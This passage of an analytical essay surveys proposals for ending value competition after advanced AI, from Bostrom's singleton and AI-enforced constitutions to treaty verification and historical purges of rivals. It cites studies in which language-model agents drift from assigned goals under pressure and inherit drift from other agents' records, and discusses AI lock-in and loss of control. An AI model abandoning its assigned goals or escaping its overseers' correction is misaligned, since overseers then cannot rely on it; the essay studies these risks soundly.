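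In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objected that invention is not a blind draw, because engineers could map which technologies lead to which and so find the black balls before anybody draws them. Such a map would make narrow bans far more practical, but it would also be very useful to anyone looking for a black ball.

His other objection is that tyranny itself produces people who want to destroy civilization. He named this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. If he is right, oppressive surveillance would increase the number of people it is meant to catch. By Bostrom's reasoning, however, doubling that number would add only about as much risk as halving it would remove, so the effect would have to be very large to defeat Bostrom's argument.

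Other critics objected to the hypothesis on political grounds. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, called it the most dramatic sign of where an uncritical embrace of security thinking may lead. They warned that a powerful group could present its own interests as those of humanity, and that treating distant risks like immediate threats could spread emergency measures far beyond what anyone intended. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, used the term "response risk" for the danger that scholars of existential risk will recommend solutions that do more harm than good. They wanted more democratic judgement in the field.

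Bostrom's summary says that a general capacity to deal with inventions that make mass destruction easy would require worldwide surveillance in real time, but he did not say that such an invention exists. Some critics overstate what he proposed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* read him too narrowly, replying that he called for mass surveillance only if a single malicious act could kill billions.

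### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is a much-cited example of a country that restricted a powerful technology for a long time. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, while rival lords were fighting for control of the country. Local smiths soon learned to copy the guns, and by the end of the century armies had thousands. In 1588 the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had subdued most of his rivals, ordered farmers to hand over their weapons, including guns. The Tokugawa shogunate, which ruled from 1603, went further. According to Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), it began to centralize gunmaking in 1607 and required smiths to get its permission before filling an order. It approved few orders other than its own, and production shrank. After the shogunate put down a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries.

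Perrin presented this as a society choosing to give up an advanced weapon, partly because the samurai, the hereditary warriors, valued the sword and disliked a tool that let a farmer kill a swordsman. Later historians have challenged that picture. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes a countryside where guns were common and farmers used them against animals that damaged crops. The samurai also kept guns in their arsenals. In 1687 the shogun Tsunayoshi ordered an inspection of village guns, and officials licensed some for hunting or scaring animals and confiscated others, so Japan's policy was closer to licensing than to a ban.

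It is also unclear how much the rules achieved. Demand for guns would have fallen anyway once the wars stopped, and the wars stopped because one family had overpowered the rest. If peace caused most of the decline in guns, the example supports Bostrom's plan to change what competition rewards more than it supports banning a tool.

Armies abroad adopted flintlocks and then rifles, while most Japanese guns remained matchlocks. The gunnery expert Takashima Shūhan demonstrated Western methods to the shogunate in 1841, but officials arrested him the following year. They pardoned him in 1853, after Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships to demand that Japan open its ports. That year the shogunate also lifted its old ban on building large ships. Several domains bought modern rifles from foreign merchants. One of them, Chōshū, drove back the shogunate's larger army in 1866, and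 the shogunate fell in 1868.

Japan's restrictions on guns had lasted so long because the country was an island with one dominant government, few centres of gunmaking and no foreign power trying to conquer it. A country that banned advanced AI on its own would have foreign rivals from the start, so the most ambitious proposals for AI are international.

### Proposals to prohibit or slow advanced AI

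In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization that campaigns on risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. In the terms used here, this is a delay with conditions for ending it, though the statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition.

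The reasons given for the prohibition include human extinction, loss of freedom and control, and economic obsolescence. Most concern loss of control, while economic obsolescence concerns people being outcompeted as workers. They don't include the argument that some values outcompete others even when AI does exactly what its owner wants. A perfectly controllable superintelligence could meet the scientific condition for lifting the prohibition and still serve a power-maximiser. If Carlsmith is right that better alignment methods don't solve this problem, the prohibition could end just when competition between values became most serious.

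In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty that sets out how a ban could be enforced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would forbid anyone to train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, track advanced chips and verify how their owners use them. The draft justifies these measures by the risks of loss of control, misuse and conflict between states, and does not depend on any claim about which values win a competition.

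A limit on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what had originally taken 27 times as many. The draft therefore also forbids research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This partly supports Kurzweil's warning that a ban on one technology spreads to related ones, although a ban on some AI research is still much narrower than giving up all technology.

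*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years and having national regulators license advanced AI under an international treaty. It would also prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed. This rule is meant to prevent humans from losing control, but it would also slow competition between values, because it would keep AI systems from redesigning their successors faster than people could inspect them.

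Governments have not agreed to anything so strict. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still urging them to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

In the United States, members of Congress had made three major proposals by early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest example of licensing, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. These powers target dangerous models and would do little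 about a safe model whose owner cares only about growth.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a delay. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These limits would slow power-maximisers along with everyone else, but most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months.

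## Who would enforce the limits, and for how long

Taxes on growth, limits on colonization and bans on technology all need someone to enforce them. National governments already tax and ban many things, so perhaps each could protect eudaemonic lives within its own borders. Bostrom argued in 2004 that this would not work for long. A country can decide which agents prosper at home, but unless its rules happen to maximise output, it will grow more slowly than countries without such rules. Selection then acts between countries instead of within them, and favours those without these protections.

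Suppose a bloc of countries grows by 4.5 per cent a period because it protects its less productive members, while a rival that starts at the same size grows by 5 per cent because it does not. The bloc's size relative to its rival halves about every 145 periods (ln 2 / ln(1.05/1.045)), so after 1,450 periods it is about a thousandth as large. If a period is a year, the bloc has plenty of time to react. But Bostrom pointed out that the long run might be quite short for uploads. If growth at these rates were daily, the bloc would lose half its relative size in under five months.

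The damage could also start early, because leaders who expect their country to fall behind have a reason to scrap its protections before a rival overtakes it. But the bloc in the example never gets poorer, so Bostrom's argument is much weaker where property is safe and nothing is left to claim.

### A single authority in many forms

Bostrom proposes that a singleton enforce the limits, since it has no outside rivals to profit from its restraint. As he defines it in a 2005 note, a singleton controls major matters such as taxes and the division of territory. A world government would not qualify if independent colonies or aliens were within reach.

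The enforcer could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Suppose that following the code costs 2 per cent of a person's income, and that followers earn 10 per cent more on trade with each other. Anyone who does more than a fifth of their trade with followers then gains by joining, so the code can spread without anybody imposing it. Even a power-maximiser would want to join, but it would also want to cheat, so Bostrom added the condition that followers must be able to monitor each other well enough to detect cheating.

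Bostrom thought people might hardly notice some singletons. A superintelligent machine could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and leave everything else to the inhabitants. They could pursue as many different goals as people do in a liberal democracy. The machine would not have to forbid experiments, because it could step in later if one turned out badly.

An authority that waits to act must still notice the danger in time and remain stronger than anything that has developed in the meantime. Such a singleton might need to watch nearly everyone, even if it rarely interfered. Bostrom expected better surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to create.

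### Three ways out of competition

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* by Guive Assadi begins with the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers usually won when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though most people would probably not have chosen this. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for any future in which competition similarly takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, whether or not the result is bad.

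Assadi names three conditions that could prevent competition between value systems: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong defensive advantage. Bostrom's singleton already covers the first two, because it includes stable alliances and shared moral codes, which Assadi would count as coordination. The two therefore disagree less than they seem to. Assadi's addition is defensive advantage, which would let each group safely ignore its competitors, so nobody would have to govern them all. He gives the example of the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, who kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

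A world government might form if national elites gradually gave up power to international bodies. Those bodies mostly lack force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that seeks a bomb, but it cannot invade. Bostrom noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, and thought another catastrophe might speed up the process. He thought life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, since human societies have grown from small bands to states and international organizations. Assadi describes the same trend but adds that no single state has ever ruled the world.

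The other route is conquest, perhaps by a country whose economy suddenly grows much faster than the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to 95. That looks too high, because a country that started at 15 per cent and grew as much relative to everyone else as Britain did would reach about 75 per cent. Even 95 per cent might not be enough. Assadi notes that a coalition with the remaining 5 per cent could have great leverage if it had nuclear weapons.

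A fishing community in Alanya, Turkey, studied by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, is an example of coordination without a government. In the 1970s the fishers agreed to limit licences and divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, and each boat then moved along by one every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. But they all wanted fish next year as well as this year, and a power-maximiser might not accept any such limit. If it didn't, the others would have to be strong enough together to keep it off their spots.

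Growing wealth might make bargains easier, because people who already have a lot usually value an extra dollar less and have more to lose in a fight. Assadi warns that this is a fact about present human psychology and might change. It would not hold for the agents that control is meant to restrain, because they never have enough.

He combines the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an unchosen future, provided that neither extinction nor an AI takeover happens first:

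P(unchosen future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

If someone puts these at 60, 70 and 50 per cent, the bound is 21 per cent. The true figure could be higher because a world government might exist and still fail to steer competition. Assadi offers no estimates of his own. He concludes that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. Moderate confidence in all three would also be enough, since giving each condition an 80 per cent chance, even after the earlier ones had failed, produces a bound of less than 1 per cent.

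The formula is a lower bound only if competition always decides the outcome when all three conditions fail. Assadi finds it hard to see how that could be avoided. But if Shulman is right that good values put their holders at only a tiny disadvantage, those holders might keep most of their share for as long as the competition lasts.

### Checking that the other side complies

Rational rivals can fail to reach a bargain that would benefit them both because each hides information from the other. For example, a country might be unable to prove that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack without showing an enemy how to destroy them. Assadi thinks cryptography might one day let the country prove that the weapons would survive without revealing anything else.

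Agreements can also fail because neither side can bind itself to keep them. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so they give it 60 per cent of the disputed land without fighting. The land makes that country stronger, and it may return with new demands. One proposed remedy is for each side to deposit a large sum with a third party and forfeit it if it breaks the agreement. The deposit has to grow with the gain from cheating. If that gain grows by 5 per cent a period, a deposit that just covers it today will cover only about half of it after 14 periods.

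*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes the same weakness in laws meant to protect humans from a more capable AI. Such laws can work by penalizing the AI for conflict, but they may not last unless the penalty stays large compared with what the AI can produce.

In a more speculative idea, which Assadi takes from Bostrom and Shulman, rivals would together build "treaty bots," robots that would enforce an agreement on their own. Neither side would have to trust the other to keep its word, only not to sabotage the robots while helping to build them.

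Assadi doubts that this would be safe. He cites the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write computer programs that look harmless to expert judges but secretly misbehave. The organizers ran the 2015 contest with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear danger. In the contest's scenario, two countries have agreed to dismantle warheads under inspection. To protect secret designs, inspectors see no measurements, only a "yes" when an object is similar enough to a trusted sample. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material would pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

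A programming language that allows mathematical proofs about code might have blocked this trick. Even then, as Assadi notes, one side could exploit a misunderstanding about what a jointly written program was supposed to do. The contest shows that an expert can hide a flaw, but it doesn't show that inspectors would usually miss one, and real inspectors could test the equipment on fakes of their own. Still, the judges could read every line of each program, and nobody can read a large neural network that way, so checking whether a rival's AI will obey a treaty may be much harder.

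Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to solve this problem by showing each other their code and then modifying themselves so that they cannot break a promise. Assadi replies that if these systems resemble present ones, their workings may be nearly as obscure to them as human brains are to humans. He also thinks it is too early to say whether technology will do more for honesty or for deception.

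### What wears control down

An authority that solved all these problems would still have to last. Assadi points out that a world government could rule for a million years and then break up, leaving most of the future to competition. Even a 50% chance of lasting that long would require a yearly risk of collapse no higher than about one in 1.4 million.

Carlsmith wonders whether anyone could keep up this much control, which would take intense foresight. One of several things he says could defeat it is value drift, since the enforcers' values can change just as their subjects' can. Preventing all change would mean freezing society, and Carlsmith wants people to keep learning and reflecting. The authority would therefore need a way to distinguish changes of mind that people would welcome from ones they would regret. Asking a generation whose values had drifted would not settle the matter, because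 it would probably welcome the result.

Internal conflict is another threat. Bostrom accepted that a singleton without outside rivals could still be overthrown by its own subjects, and he wanted it to tax or ban whatever might eventually overturn its constitution. Taxes are less effective at controlling a faction inside the government, because that faction may help set the taxes.

Selection can also continue within the controlling body. An agency that polices dangerous agents might give larger budgets to the branches that report more threats. Branches that exaggerate would then grow and train more of the new staff, and after enough rounds the agency might care mainly about its own size. Carlsmith asks whether a controller would have to stop selection at every level, from individual ideas to whole institutions, and what that would mean. Assadi cites Hanson's related worry that organizations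 and legal systems tend to rot with age and that a world government would have no competitors to keep it effective.

Finally, something may happen that the constitution's drafters did not foresee, such as an invention or a change in the environment. Futurists often assume that invention will eventually run out, at a stage called technological maturity, and that whoever is in charge will then be able to shape the world at will. Carlsmith doubts both assumptions. They also fit badly with the rest of the proposal, because a government that bans dangerous research will take longer to reach technological maturity, and until it does, it can't know which surprises are left.

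### Constitutions that an AI enforces

Past rulers died, and they could not choose exactly what their successors would value. In *AGI and Lock-in* (October 2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any human job better or more cheaply, could remove both limits. They thought AGI could preserve a detailed statement of values without losing information, and that institutions built on it could pursue those values faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, they expected it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

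The philosopher William MacAskill describes how this might work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power trains an AGI to enforce a constitution, then gives it authority over a police force and army made up of AI systems and robots. It stores copies of the original AGI in many places. As the working systems learn and change, it runs one of these copies to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to letting the US Supreme Court summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

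Storage is the easy part. Suppose there are ten copies, each has a 1 per cent chance of being lost in any century, and the AGI replaces lost copies at the end of each century. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century at any point in a million years is about one in ten quadrillion. That figure would not apply if an enemy attacked every copy at once, but accidents and decay would hardly matter.

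Making sure that the stored copy judges well is harder. An original AGI that wakes after 10,000 years would have no information about the world it has to assess, so it must rely on records kept by the systems it is there to check. Experiments with present AI agents suggest that this reliance could be a weakness. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent tested tended to drift further from its assigned goal when long tasks required it to adapt and it was under pressure to pursue other goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), more recent agents ran a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation and mostly kept to their goal of maximising profit, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they first received the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and did not return to their goal.

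This drift happened within a single task, and a fresh copy of the model would start without it. Resetting an AGI could therefore undo some kinds of drift, as the proposal assumes. But the fresh copy could acquire the same drift again from the records it reads.

The working systems will also design their own successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could assure other countries that its AI will not help trample on them. A promise about one system means little if that system can help build another without the same restriction, so each system would have to pass the restriction on. Developers cannot yet reliably steer even one system, and steering many generations would presumably be harder. The paper adds that people usually want to be able to change an AI's goals to correct mistakes, which a permanent guarantee would deliberately prevent.

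AI could do more to prevent rebellion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that no regime can be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, whereas it should be much easier to secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters. MacAskill also imagines Stalin uploading himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with his copies. That might be less stable than he suggests, because the copies would be rivals if each wanted to rule in person. They would have much less to fight about if they shared a goal that does not depend on who holds power, such as upholding a constitution.

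Human subjects might also stop rebelling if a regime could design each new generation to approve of it. MacAskill notes that such a regime would hardly need surveillance. This would be the most durable form of control, but the regime would be deciding in advance what everyone thinks.

AI enforcement also leaves open who controls the enforcer. *Human-AI Mutualism* argues that if one AI enforces the laws on others, the outcome depends entirely on how much that AI cares about humans, or, if AI remains a tool, on how much the people who control it care about everyone else. A singleton with an AI police force could end competition, but its founders would have to align the police before giving them power.

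### When temporary power becomes permanent

Rulers may not need a perfect system at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a world government secures its power for ten years, uses that time to find a way to hold on for another 20, uses those 20 to prepare for the next 40, and so on.

How long the government is likely to stay in power depends on whether each term is safer than the one before. If it has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every term, whatever the term's length, it has about a 17 per cent chance of surviving the 17 terms needed to last 1.3 million years. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves with every term, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. Escape velocity requires the rulers to keep finding better ways to protect themselves, and Carlsmith's list gives reasons why they might not.

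MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in" because a society can keep changing after an event has settled roughly where it will end up. He does not claim that any particular regime will last forever. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This figure is his own judgement, not a calculation.

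In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objected that MacAskill's earlier account of lock-in, in the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, mixed up two ways values might stop changing. A lasting power could take over and impose its own values, or open competition could continue until the fittest values had spread everywhere. The distinction matters because avoiding a singleton does not keep the future open indefinitely. Assadi also expects that if technology stops advancing, whatever practices are most competitive at that point may stay dominant for good.

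How long control has to last depends partly on how easily settlers in space can defend what they hold. If defence is easy, an authority might need to survive only until it had divided up the stars within reach, since each owner could then keep its share without help. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output could launch small probes towards every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach, so the division could come soon after an industrial boom driven by AI. But the most distant probes would travel for billions of years and would have to keep to the division when they arrived. If conquest stays easy, control would have to last for as long as rivals can reach each other. The expansion of the universe will eventually separate groups of galaxies for good, but only after tens of billions of years, and rivals within the same group could still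 fight after that.

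## Rulers who killed potential rivals

An authority that has to last for billions of years has a strong motive to remove anyone who might overthrow it. In his July talk, Carlsmith compared top-down control to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children, though they had done nothing wrong, so that they could not grow up and replace him. Many real rulers have also killed potential rivals, and their record gives some evidence on whether this made them safer.

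### Cronus and Zeus

The story comes from Hesiod's *Theogony*, a poem from about 700 BC. Cronus had taken power by castrating his father, Heaven. After his parents warned him that a son would overthrow him, he swallowed each of his children at birth. Their mother, Rhea, hid the sixth child, Zeus, and gave Cronus a stone wrapped in baby clothes, which he swallowed instead. When Zeus grew up, he defeated his father, who vomited up the stone and then the other children. After a ten-year war, Zeus locked Cronus and his allies beneath the earth.

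Cronus's precaution gave his wife and all his children a reason to turn on him. Zeus then received a similar warning, that his wife Metis would bear Athena and then a son who would rule gods and men. He swallowed Metis while she was pregnant with Athena, who was later born from his head. Zeus kept his throne by preventing the son's conception, at the expense of Metis, whereas Cronus had attacked children who already existed and failed.

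### The Ottoman law of fratricide

The Ottomans had no rule about which son should inherit the throne. Adult princes governed provinces, where they gathered supporters, and the strongest took power when the sultan died. After Timur defeated Bayezid I at Ankara in 1402, Bayezid's sons fought each other for the empire for eleven years. A law attributed to Mehmed II, who ruled from 1451 to 1481, declared it fitting for whichever of his sons became sultan to kill his brothers "for the order of the world". The surviving copies were made later, and some historians doubt that he wrote all of it, but he followed the practice himself. According to A. D. Alderson's *Structure of the Ottoman Dynasty*, Mehmed had his infant brother killed when he came to power, then executed the officer who had carried out the order because the court was so shocked.

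The sultans feared that rival heirs would divide the empire, as had happened to the Carolingians in Europe and the Seljuks in Anatolia. When Mehmed II died, his son Cem proposed a division to his brother Bayezid II. Bayezid refused and defeated him, but fear of Cem's return dominated Bayezid's foreign policy until Cem died in exile in 1495. To avoid such a threat, Murad III had five brothers killed on a single day in 1574, and his son Mehmed III had all nineteen of his brothers strangled on 28 January 1595.

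The legal historian Ekrem Buğra Ekinci defends the practice in *The History of Fratricide in the Ottoman Empire*. He counts 60 executed princes, of whom 16 had revolted and seven had tried to. The other 37 were executed for what jurists called the common benefit. Ekinci calls such an execution "a precaution rather than a punishment" and compares it to detaining a suspect or keeping violent football fans out of a stadium, although those measures are temporary.

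Ekinci's main argument is that a few deaths prevented many. In *Osmanlı Hukukunda Şehzade Katli*, an article on the killing of princes in Ottoman law, he points to princes' revolts that had the support of enemy states and killed thousands. He also cites the scholar Karmi (d. 1624), who approved of killing three people to protect thirty. If a civil war killed 5,000 people, executing one prince would save lives on average as long as it reduced the chance of war by more than one in 5,000. But a similar increase in the chance of war would lead to more deaths, so the argument depends on whether the law made war less likely or more likely.

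The law gave princes a strong reason to fight. Suppose a prince values the throne at 10, a quiet life at 4 and death at 0, and anyone who fights and loses dies. If the winner spares brothers who stay out of the fight, the prince should join it only if his chance of winning is above 40 per cent. If the winner will kill every brother, the prince should fight however small his chance is. For this reason, Alderson blames the princes' revolts partly on the law. The sons of Bayezid II fought over the throne while he was still alive, and one of them, Selim I, deposed him in 1512. The rivalry among Suleyman I's sons lasted more than fifteen years.

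Yet Alderson also defends the law, crediting it with 650 years of unbroken rule by one family and with less internal strife than western Europe had. This gives the law too much credit, because only about 150 of those years passed between the accession of Mehmed II and that of Ahmed I, who let his brother Mustafa live in 1603. By then the public had turned against the practice, largely because of the nineteen deaths in 1595, as History Today's *Heads Will Roll* reports.

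Surviving princes now lived in a guarded part of the palace called the Kafes, or cage, where they learned little about government and could not have children. The throne usually passed to the oldest male of the family. Princes no longer fought civil wars, but soldiers and palace factions deposed sultans nine times between 1618 and 1808, compared with once between 1451 and 1603.

This is the best evidence for the defenders. A living brother gave rebels someone to put on the throne, and Ogier de Busbecq, an ambassador to Suleyman I, had already observed that soldiers who did not get what they wanted would call out blessings on the sultan's brother. Selim III let his cousins live. In 1808 one of them, Mustafa IV, had him killed, and a few months later the other, Mahmud II, had Mustafa killed. Mahmud was then the only man left in the dynasty, and he reigned until 1839. However, the empire was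 also weaker by then, and the cage had produced sultans with no experience of ruling, so sparing rivals was not the only reason for the depositions.

The killings also put the dynasty at risk. In 1640 the dying Murad IV, who had already executed three brothers, ordered the death of Ibrahim, his last surviving brother and only heir. Their mother saved the family by pretending the order had been carried out.

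### Stalin and the Red Army

By 1937 Stalin had dominated the Soviet Union for almost a decade, and his generals had not tried to overthrow him. But Germany and Japan were arming, and he feared that a war would give hidden enemies a chance to act. His colleague Vyacheslav Molotov still defended the purges decades later, saying that because of them the country had no fifth column when war came. In *The Red Army and the Great Terror* (2015), Peter Whitewood argues that Stalin sincerely believed foreign agents had infiltrated the army.

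In June 1937 a secret court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other commanders to death, using confessions that interrogators had beaten out of them. Three of the army's five marshals and 13 of its 15 army commanders died in the purge. Losses among lower ranks were smaller than historians once thought. Roger Reese found in *The Red Army and the Great Purges* (1993) that about 34,000 officers lost their posts in 1937 and 1938, but that the army had reinstated roughly 11,600 of them by 1940. The permanent losses were about 8 per cent of the officer corps in 1937 and 4 per cent in 1938, while earlier accounts had put them at a quarter to a half.

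An officer's risk of being purged rose steeply with rank, as one would expect if Stalin was judging people by what they could do to him. By that standard, removing the most capable person makes someone else the greatest threat. Five of the eight commanders on the court that condemned Tukhachevsky later died in the purge.

Stalin faced no coup and died in office in 1953, but this doesn't show that the purge protected him, because historians have found no convincing evidence of a plot, and a Soviet court cleared Tukhachevsky in 1957. The damage to the army became clear after the Soviet Union attacked Finland in November 1939. The Soviets won within four months, but about 127,000 of their soldiers died, roughly five times as many as the Finns lost. In May 1941 a German officer back from Moscow reported that the Soviet officer corps would need twenty years to recover, which encouraged the German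 leadership in its plan to invade that June. Even without the purge, the army would have been short of experienced officers, because it roughly tripled in size between 1938 and 1941.

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) helps separate the effect of political control from other influences on a war's outcome by comparing units and periods within the same country. Saddam Hussein at first promoted Iraqi officers for loyalty, restricted their training and made decisions himself. After serious defeats by Iran in 1986, he loosened these controls for part of the army, which then fought much better and won a series of battles in 1988. Because the country, ruler and enemy stayed the same, the change in control is a likely cause, although Iran was also exhausted by then.

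Some rulers guard against coups by splitting the armed forces into rival organizations, a milder precaution than shooting generals but one with the same purpose. In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars*, Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt (2011) studied wars between 1967 and 1999. They found that an army suffered worse losses relative to its enemy's if its government had split its forces more than the enemy's government had.

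*Fighting for Tyranny* (Arturas Rozenas, Roya Talibova and Yuri Zhukov, 2024) used more than 100 million Soviet personnel records from the Second World War to study how Stalin's prewar repression affected soldiers. Soldiers from places that had suffered more repression were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to shirk, but they won fewer medals for bravery. The researchers concluded that repression produced obedience at the expense of initiative. They measured repression in soldiers' home districts, so the result concerns the effect of terror on a population, not the loss of particular commanders.

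### The First Emperor and the scholars

The Ottoman princes all wanted the same throne, and Stalin suspected his marshals of wanting his job. The ancient Chinese state of Qin was fighting over what people should value as well as over power. To build its power, it had long rewarded its subjects for farming and fighting and for little else, and in 221 BC it conquered its last rival. The *Book of Lord Shang*, a collection associated with the minister who designed this system, lists ritual, music, classical poetry and benevolence among the "lice" that weaken a state.

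The main account comes from Sima Qian, a historian who wrote about a century later. At a banquet in 213 BC, a scholar urged the First Emperor to follow ancient custom and grant territories to his relatives. The chancellor, Li Si, answered that scholars were using the past to criticize the present, which lowered the ruler's standing and encouraged factions. On his advice, the emperor ordered the burning of other states' histories and of privately owned copies of the classical *Poems*, the *Documents* and the writings of the various schools of thought. The order exempted books on medicine, divination and farming, and copies held by the court's scholars. Anyone who used the past to attack the present was to die along with their family. The next year, two magicians who had promised the emperor a drug of immortality insulted him and ran away, and he is supposed to have then put more than 460 scholars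 to death.

Modern historians doubt parts of this. Sima Qian served the Han dynasty, which had replaced Qin and had reasons to discredit it. Ulrich Neininger argued in *Burying the Scholars Alive* (1983) that the story of the 460 is largely a legend about Confucian martyrs. Martin Kern stressed in *The Stele Inscriptions of Ch'in Shih-huang* (2000) that Qin kept classical scholars at court and used their learning in its monuments. On this view, the state wanted a monopoly on the classics, which would make the policy closer to licensing than to destruction. The exemption for the court's copies supports this view.

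Whichever version is true, the dynasty did not become secure. The emperor died in 210 BC. His eldest son, Fusu, had objected to the treatment of the scholars and had been sent to the frontier, where he killed himself after receiving a forged order to do so. A younger son took the throne and, according to Sima Qian, executed twelve of his brothers and ten of his sisters. Rebellion broke out in 209 BC, and the dynasty fell within about three years.

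Conscripts rather than scholars began the revolt. Sima Qian writes that rain had delayed them and the penalty for lateness was death, so they had nothing to lose by rebelling. He may have exaggerated the law, since Qin legal texts found in 1975 prescribe only fines for lateness on labour service. He also says that followers of Confucius joined the rebels because Qin had burned their books.

The values that Qin attacked outlasted the dynasty. Scholars had hidden some texts and memorized others. The Han lifted the ban in 191 BC, and in 136 BC, 77 years after the burning, it created official posts for teaching five Confucian classics, which remained central to Chinese government for most of the next two thousand years. Most of the histories of the conquered states are lost. An authority that wants to suppress a value system thus has a problem that the sultans who killed rival princes did not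 have, because an idea can survive in one person's memory or in a text hidden behind a wall.

### Why killing one rival can create another

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a ruler choosing a minister whom plotters may try to recruit. If one plot in four would succeed, a mediocre minister who cannot tell which one faces a three-in-four chance of execution if he joins a plot, so he stays loyal. An able minister can tell which plot is likely to succeed, so he joins it and reports the other three. A minister with poor judgment is therefore safest for the ruler, and the model predicts that weak rulers will choose mediocre ministers. According to the model, one reason dictators employ less talent than democracies do is that a dictator cannot credibly promise to spare a minister who plots and fails.

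*The Killing Game* (Egorov and Sonin, 2015) examines the choice facing the winner of a fight for the throne, who can execute the loser or let him live to fight again. Execution brings a period of quiet, but it also gives the winner a reputation. If he later loses the throne, the new ruler may be too afraid of him to spare him. Execution can therefore make a king less likely to lose the throne but more likely to be killed. Suppose that a king who spares his rival has a 30 per cent chance of losing the throne, and that his successor would kill him one time in five. His risk of a violent death is 6 per cent. If he executes the rival, his chance of losing the throne falls to 20 per cent, but his successor will certainly kill him, so his risk of a violent death rises to 20 per cent.

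In the model, rulers have a much stronger motive to kill potential rivals where the throne is hereditary, which is consistent with the Ottoman case. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin found that repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises what he stands to lose, so he cares more about loyalty and less about competence in the people around him, and fewer of them can stop a disastrous mistake.

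These models show how the incentives could work but do not measure anything. The best data concern rulers who dealt with rivals differently, by fixing in advance who would inherit. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, compared 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. A king without a clear heir cannot assure his supporters that the regime will outlive him, so they begin to prepare for a struggle. But naming an heir creates someone who gains from the king's death. Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, eases both problems because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is usually young enough to wait.

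Domestic rivals deposed 16 per cent of monarchs under primogeniture, 49 per cent where elites chose the king, and 57 per cent where the throne passed to the king's brother. Deposition here includes murder and death in a civil war. Secure kings may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture, so the study also compared periods within the same state. The risk of deposition at any given time was still 66 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election.

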